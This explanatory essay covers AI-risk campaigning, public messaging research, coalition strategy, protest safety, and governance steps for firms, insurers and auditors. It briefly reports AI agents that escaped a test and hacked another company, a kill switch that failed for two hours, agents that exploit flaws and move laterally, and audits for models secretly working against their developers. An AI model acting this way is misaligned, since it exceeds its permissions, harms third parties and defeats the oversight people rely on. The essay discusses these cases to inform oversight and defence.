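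Correcting a false claim about AI may leave readers better informed but no more concerned. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found in 2019 that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him.

Wiblin argues that people should post about AI because somebody is running bot farms on X to make it look as if most people want to speed it up. He sees such posts every day but doesn't know who is behind them, and he is only guessing that they probably mislead journalists and officials. If he is right, real people could correct the impression by posting often. But hundreds of people repeating the same points would look like another bot farm, so they should write in their own words.

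Videos take more work and can reach more people. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, helps creators bring AI safety to YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. A funder can compare creators by cost per minute watched. Suppose a video costs $20,000 and 500,000 people watch it for an average of six minutes. That is 3 million minutes, at about 0.7 cents each. If four-fifths of the viewers already follow the subject, a minute with a new viewer costs about 3.3 cents. Both figures assume that every minute is equally useful, so a misleading video would score as well as an accurate one.

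### What message experiments found

Many people who agree that AI could be catastrophic do nothing about it. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40% agreed. Neither survey shows whether anyone wrote a letter or went to a meeting afterwards.

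Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages on six themes and surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of six.

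This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still move many people. It also records what people say would persuade them. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers have a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to involve the public in AI, and one of their co-authors works for Blue State, a communications agency.

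Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, went further in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and more than a quarter later signed a real petition. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The American survey had no environmental theme, which may partly explain why jobs came first there. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, notes that messages that work in an experiment could fail in a real campaign.

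So extinction came last in two countries, under two methods. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast something can grow when it keeps doubling, and pay more attention to things that resemble their own experience. Internet searches fit the third reason. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

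But the first reason is hard to reconcile with the huge audience for Coxon's warning in September 2026. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert said that "extinction wakes the public up". Jasmine Sun credited the Hugging Face breach instead, pointing out that people had already been talking about extinction for years. Her explanation fits the timing better, though it leaves open whether the breach would have had the same effect without those years of warnings.

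This supports the modest advice to mention extinction, but not in the first sentence. A speaker could begin: "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers." They could then explain that companies can't reliably control these systems, and that some of the people building them fear a more capable version could kill everyone. Someone whose main worry is extinction shouldn't talk only about jobs in the hope of raising extinction later, because listeners who discover the tactic will have good reason to distrust the speaker.

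### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

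Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI could do, how likely AI was to do it and how much it would matter. The table compares those who read about threats to humanity with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

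| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to threaten humanity (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is the best evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found no such fall. In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

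Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. Participants could also worry about both extinction and present harms, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A campaigner can fairly cite Hoes and Gilardi against the claim that extinction talk makes ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but not against the claim that it shifts funding.

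### A broad coalition or a narrow cause

If jobs, children and data centres move more people, campaigners on AI risk could join forces with people who already care about those issues. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued for this, drawing on interviews with both sides. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks Congress will pass AI legislation whatever safety researchers do, and that the groups that have organised will shape it. He doubts that AI safety can match the industry's money without allies. Akshyae Singh, who cofounded The Frame, complains that people in the field want proof that an approach works before they try it.

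Anton Leicht, the policy writer who liked the Great American AI Act, disagrees. He fears that a movement that took up everyone's complaints would stop campaigning about the risk of extinction. The demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to building data centres, don't always make good policy. He thinks the movement's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

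Conservatives are having the same argument. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan defend protests against data centres as a necessary step towards regulating superintelligence. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira doubted that this would work fast enough.

A formal alliance existed well before September. In March, unions, a congress of Christian leaders and the Institute for Family Studies endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and Seismic. According to *Protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), a petition that campaigners started in August, the declaration's first demand is "Keep Humans in Charge". That wording can cover both a worker's fear of being managed by a robot and a researcher's fear of losing control of AI, so groups with different concerns can easily sign it, but its breadth makes it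 hard to turn into a law.

The events of September gave each side some support. Sun thinks the Hugging Face breach linked public anger about data centres to worries about safety. The left's distrust of safety researchers also weakened, and she gives Senator Bernie Sanders much of the credit. Both points favour McCoy. But Coxon, who set off the surge of attention, was an insider backed by senior colleagues, so Leicht could reasonably reply that expert credibility helped cause the surge.

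The midterms are a harder test for the coalition, because the AI measures that voters passed were about data centres and do little to make frontier models safer. Some allies still raise the central concern. In late November, Sanders again warned about AI escaping human control, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But both are among the politicians keenest on the issue, so their statements are weak evidence of what the rest of the coalition would insist on in a negotiation.

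The choice between a narrow campaign and a broad coalition depends on how likely each is to get a law passed and how likely that law is to cover frontier AI. If a narrow campaign has a 5% chance of getting a law, and that law would be 90% likely to cover frontier AI, the campaign has a 4.5% chance of success. A broad coalition with a 30% chance of getting a law does better as long as that law is more than 15% likely to cover frontier AI. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger that Congress might pass a law on chatbots and children and then consider AI dealt with.

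Separate groups can reduce this danger by working together on shared demands while each keeps its own. Before joining a coalition, a group can write down the one provision it won't trade away, such as outside testing of frontier models, and tell its partners. In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026) proposes a stricter kind of group, called Firebell, whose members would all endorse a single statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. Grace hopes a simple statement will keep the message from drifting, but it would also keep out people who want safety tests but don't accept the word "emergency".

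### Marches and pledges

Protests about AI risk have been small. "Stop the AI Race", in San Francisco in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, according to Transformer. PauseAI's largest protest up to that point, in London a month earlier, drew about 300. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Signing takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in support, but the petitioners also had a specific local decision to stop.

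Comparing turnout at two London marches this winter would be a rough test of the two approaches. Shapira announced PauseAI UK's "March Against AI Extinction" for 21 November. Pull The Plug, which describes itself as a non-violent grassroots movement, called a march for 5 December. Its announcement lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but doesn't mention extinction. Organisers' contacts and the weather also affect turnout.

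To avoid a small march, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has promised to hold one in Washington only if 100,000 people sign up first. Many people would travel to a huge march but not a tiny one, and the pledge commits them only if enough others sign up. But signing is easy, so many signatories may not come. If one in five did, the march would draw 20,000 people, more than 60 times PauseAI's turnout in London.

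PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, two groups people might consider joining, had split acrimoniously by September. Astral Codex Ten sides with PauseAI Global but says PauseAI US's members aren't "monsters", and suggests StopTheRace as another option in the United States. Newcomers don't need to settle the dispute and can instead ask each group what it is doing locally, who makes its decisions and how it deals with members who break its rules.

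Some of these groups are short of money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) thinks grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, and that money would be most useful within weeks. But Gates founded a grassroots group, and most of the organisations in the article wrote their own descriptions, which nobody checked independently. Donors should therefore ask for turnout figures and a budget before giving much.

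Research on other movements suggests that a radical group can help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people who read about activists using radical tactics saw a moderate group with the same cause as reasonable by comparison and became more supportive of it. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. PauseAI combines a far-reaching demand with conventional marches, so the experiments give little reason to think it makes moderate groups more popular.

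These findings don't justify violence either, because participants were reacting to descriptions of groups, with no real victims. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s found that peaceful protests by Black activists moved white voters nearby towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans.

### Keeping violence out

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, but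 they reportedly had no connection with him.

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the companies shut down.

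Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate campaigning haven't led to the violence one might expect. That may be true in general, but the man arrested in April had apparently been in contact with a campaign group for some time. An average of one message every three weeks would not have stood out. Groups need rules that don't depend on noticing one person in a crowd:

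1. **Reject violence without exceptions.** Say publicly that no estimate of the danger from AI justifies violence, threats or harassment. A person who believes everyone is about to die may otherwise see arson as the lesser evil.
2. **Stay away from homes.** Protest at offices, and never share home addresses or details about anyone's family.
3. **Ban violent jokes and metaphors.** This includes talk of burning buildings, and it applies to spokespeople as well as members.
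4. **Name the moderators.** Decide in advance who will read the group's public channels, and who will call the police if someone hints at an attack.
5. **Plan marches with stewards and the police.** Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* describes a march between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and X with a friendly police escort. When someone started chanting "You will not replace us!", a slogan of white nationalists at Charlottesville in 2017, the other marchers hushed them.

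### Speaking accurately

Campaigners' material can mislead. Wiblin suggests telling politicians that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company "without anyone telling them to". But according to Lambert, OpenAI had told the model to hack. A careful speaker can say that OpenAI gave its agents a hacking task and they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Wiblin also says large majorities want AI developed more carefully even if that reduces America's lead over China. But in the CBS News poll most people also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so anyone repeating Wiblin's claim needs to name the poll and give its exact question.

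These rules help with most talks, posts and interviews:

1. **Separate events from forecasts.** The Hugging Face breach happened. Human extinction is something that some experts fear.
2. **Define the main term and explain the danger.** rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that an advert by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute neither defined superintelligence nor said why it might kill people. Some viewers may think of Trump's new name for AI. One commenter replied that many people already know the idea, but a speaker can rarely be sure of that.
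3. **Say what people did.** The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, by a member of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies public communication, warns that describing AI agents as film villains leads people to think about punishing the agents. "OpenAI failed to contain its agents" directs attention to the company, which a government can regulate.
4. **Don't call AI unstoppable.** The same article argues that this makes regulation sound pointless. If Congress is slow, name the bill it could pass.
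5. **Say what a figure measures.** Wiblin's claim that AI can complete tasks twice as long every four months or so refers to a measure based largely on software tasks, which counts the length of task that a model completes half the time.
6. **Disclose jobs, donors and shares** that might affect the speaker's opinion.
7. **Correct mistakes where they appeared.** A later post elsewhere won't reach the same people.

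A forecast needs an event, a probability, a date and a source. "AI will wipe us out by 2030" has an event and a date but presents a fear as a fact. A better version is: "Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, says a 10% chance that it wipes us out within ten years is not unreasonable. He also says nobody knows how to estimate this, and other leading scientists, such as Yann LeCun, aren't worried about it." A speaker with only ten seconds can say that AI might kill everyone and that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. If someone asks for the speaker's own number, "I don't know, but I think it's high enough to justify outside safety tests" is a good answer.

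## Steps for organisations whose main work is not AI safety

Hospitals may buy AI systems, insurers may pay for the damage those systems do, and churches may help people who are frightened of them, though none of these organisations can set the pace of AI development. Accountants and security firms also have a new role, because AI companies have promised to let outsiders check their work.

### Telling a useful step from a gesture

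Four questions help to separate a useful step from a gesture:

1. Who is responsible for it, by name?
2. How much money or working time does that person have?
3. What decision could the result change?
4. On what date will someone check whether it worked?

A hospital that only announces a commitment to responsible AI hasn't settled who will do the work, how much time they will have, what they will decide or by when. It could settle all four by giving its head of pharmacy two days a week until March to decide whether an AI agent may keep reordering drugs without approval.

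In September, staff at Ketryx, which makes software for medical device companies, decided at a team dinner to review the company's risk-management systems. They had good reason to, because an error could lead to an injection of the wrong drug. But the decision is useful only if someone has the time to do the review and the authority to delay a product.

### Firms that use AI

In a Deloitte survey, 74% of companies planned to use AI agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026). Deloitte sells help with this, so it benefits from a large gap. Most firms can make a start without consultants:

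1. **List where agents can act without approval.** For each agent, write down what it can read, change, spend and send. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a firm that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent could exploit a flaw itself, move through other systems and expose private data, although no outsider had broken in.
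2. **Set limits and keep logs.** Require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and store the logs where the agent can't edit them. Test the off switch too. On 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate.
3. **Patch faster.** A firm that installs urgent security updates after 30 days gives attackers ten times as long as one that takes three. Encryption needs attention as well. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported in December that the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House saw no immediate and widespread threat, so small firms can mostly rely on their suppliers' updates.
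4. **Plan for a breach.** Decide who will disconnect systems and how staff will work without them, then practise restoring a backup. A vice president at the security company Quest Software said its customers had begun preparing to be hacked, having previously assumed it wouldn't happen, according to the Hindustan Times.
5. **Put safety terms in purchasing contracts.** Besides incident reports, a buyer can ask for the results of outside tests, warning before the supplier changes the model, and a clause on who pays if an agent harms someone else. A small firm can't negotiate this with a large AI company, but its trade association could ask on behalf of all its members.

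### Insurers and their customers

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover some of the damage it causes. Insurers are now moving to exclude that damage. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that since January 2026 they have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. However, insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

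The law firm Stewarts thinks a typical cyber policy may still pay the victim of an attack by an AI agent (*When AI Goes Rogue*, 2026). The policy of the firm that ran the agent may not cover damage to others. Any firm using agents should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether it is covered if an agent damages someone else's systems. It should also ask whether the cover continues after the supplier updates the model, since some AI policies insure only a named model used for a stated purpose.

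Insurers find AI risks hard to price, partly because they have few past claims to learn from and because one fault could affect thousands of customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year and, if the claims are independent, will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and a fault in it triggers every claim at once, the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

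MSIG, QBE and Beazley have responded to AI agents by reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. This helps to settle who pays for a loss but does little to prevent one. Inspection can do more to prevent losses. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now test products from cars to medical devices. An insurer could similarly charge less to firms that limit their agents and keep logs, then compare their claims with those of other customers.

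Some warnings about insurance are also sales pitches. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) reported that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in policies that didn't mention it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

### New work for auditors

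The White House Accord and a new Illinois law have created demand for people who can check frontier AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) is the source for the Accord's dates.

| Date | What companies have to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls | No |
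| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim for a board committee to have reviewed compliance | No |
| From 1 January 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes, in Illinois |

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no detailed testing standards and names no auditors. OpenAI has chosen four outside groups for its first round. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in a large training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. This work could be valuable, but the public would not learn from it whether someone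 could steal a model or whether managers follow their own safety rules.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader audit. Several of them work for organisations that could be paid to carry one out. The table restates their proposal as questions and lists who could help answer each.

| Question | Evidence an auditor needs | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
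| Can people misuse the models, for example to make weapons? | Tests of versions without safeguards; records of misuse | AI evaluators, with biologists or security specialists |
| Do the models do things nobody intended? | Training records, monitoring logs and the models' written reasoning | AI evaluators |
| Could someone steal or sabotage a model? | Attempted break-ins; lists of who has access | Security firms |
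| Do products harm users, for example by encouraging self-harm? | Complaints and usage records | Clinicians and social scientists |
| Do managers follow the company's safety rules? | Board papers, staff interviews and records of computing use | Accountants and other specialists in internal controls |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a narrower audit. The auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, which include writing a plan for catastrophic risks and following it. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass. But the auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

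Even a good audit has limits, and so do tests of the models. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two impossible for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure results from model tests "tell us much outside of the specific settings" tested (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

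### Who is qualified

No single profession has all the skills needed to audit AI developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) notes that the state requires auditors to be competent but has no licence or register for them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules, while evaluation groups understand the models. Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, suggest that research ties to AI companies would disqualify many evaluators. That may go too far, because the Illinois Act forbids a "financial interest" without defining the term, and it allows companies to pay their auditors.

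The obvious solution is for accountants, evaluators and security firms to bid together. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI evaluation. If each of the six companies in the Accord needed 20 specialists for three months a year, the field could manage the total of 30 person-years. Permanent teams of the same size would need 120 people, many of whom would have to leave other safety work.

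### When the audited company pays

In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned millions from it in consulting fees, had ignored signs of fraud. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence of how payment affects audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

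- Plants had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's safety.

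Illinois forbids companies to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but companies still choose and pay their auditors and can replace them the next year. Gujarat also had strict rules on paper, including a threat to ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, but they want more evidence before recommending any of these.

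In the meantime, auditors can protect themselves by asking for a multi-year contract that the company can't end because of a bad report, and by refusing to sell the company consulting. They should also publish their fee and the hours worked. In Gujarat, audits were often priced below the cost of taking the measurements they were supposed to contain.

### Professional bodies

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which represents accountants, issued guidance on what AI means for financial reporting and audits (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). Five days later it announced a certification with AIUC for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

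Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become one of the first firms accredited to audit AI agents against AIUC's standard. The accreditation followed a supervised audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. The auditor reviews an agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Buyers can ask for this certification, which is more specific than a promise of responsible AI. But AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, so an independent body should check whether certified agents cause fewer incidents.

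Professional bodies for doctors, lawyers or engineers could begin by telling members which tasks an AI agent must not complete without a person's approval, and by collecting anonymous reports of failures. They could review those reports each year to see whether the guidance needs changing.

### Universities, charities and religious groups

A university can host evaluators whose salaries don't depend on AI companies. HAL, a Princeton University group, helped found the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the forum has since published its first statement of standards. In Gujarat, engineering colleges and similar institutions audit the most polluting plants. Duflo and colleagues studied only private auditors, so their experiment doesn't show whether colleges are more honest.

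Safety work fits best where it overlaps with what a university already does. A medical school, for example, could test whether AI models give dangerous advice about drugs, and its students would learn from the results. Any contract with an AI company should let researchers publish unfavourable findings and allow the company to remove only trade secrets and dangerous details.

Charities can contribute evidence that nobody else has. A debt advice charity, for example, could record how often AI-generated voices or messages trick its clients into sending money. The federal government's new AI task force intends to consult public interest groups and religious organisations, and to report within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027,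 so charities should submit a short note with figures by early January.

Signing a joint letter takes less work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to share its rules for reviewing frontier models with Congress. A specific request like this is better than a general statement of concern, but the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of other events in Washington that month.

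Christopher Benek, a Miami minister who wrote a guide to AI for church leaders, took several questions about AI at a Bible study in the week Jacob Coxon resigned. A congregation could follow up such questions with an evening discussion that includes someone who thinks the danger is real and someone who doubts it. Ministers already comfort frightened people as part of their job, and they can do so without an opinion on when superintelligence will arrive.

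### The case for doing no more than ordinary good security

Many organisations could reasonably stop at good security. That same week Sean Byrnes, who coaches executives, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event near San Francisco, and none took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He said they see AI's mistakes up close. A dozen people is a tiny sample, and AI that makes mistakes still needs supervision. But a bakery's AI policy won't affect how OpenAI trains its models, and the incidents that summer in which AI agents attacked other companies caused no reported damage.

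Ordinary security measures also protect a small organisation against much of the harm it is likely to face from AI. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after fraudsters used AI-generated copies of colleagues on a video call to get money transferred. Requiring staff to ring back on a known number before sending money would help prevent this kind of fraud.

The argument is weaker for hospitals, power companies and any firm whose agents can reach other people's systems, because their mistakes can injure people who never agreed to the risk. It is also weaker for governments and other very large buyers, since AI companies may change a product to keep them as customers. The bakery's owner can install updates, test a backup and introduce the call-back rule in an afternoon.
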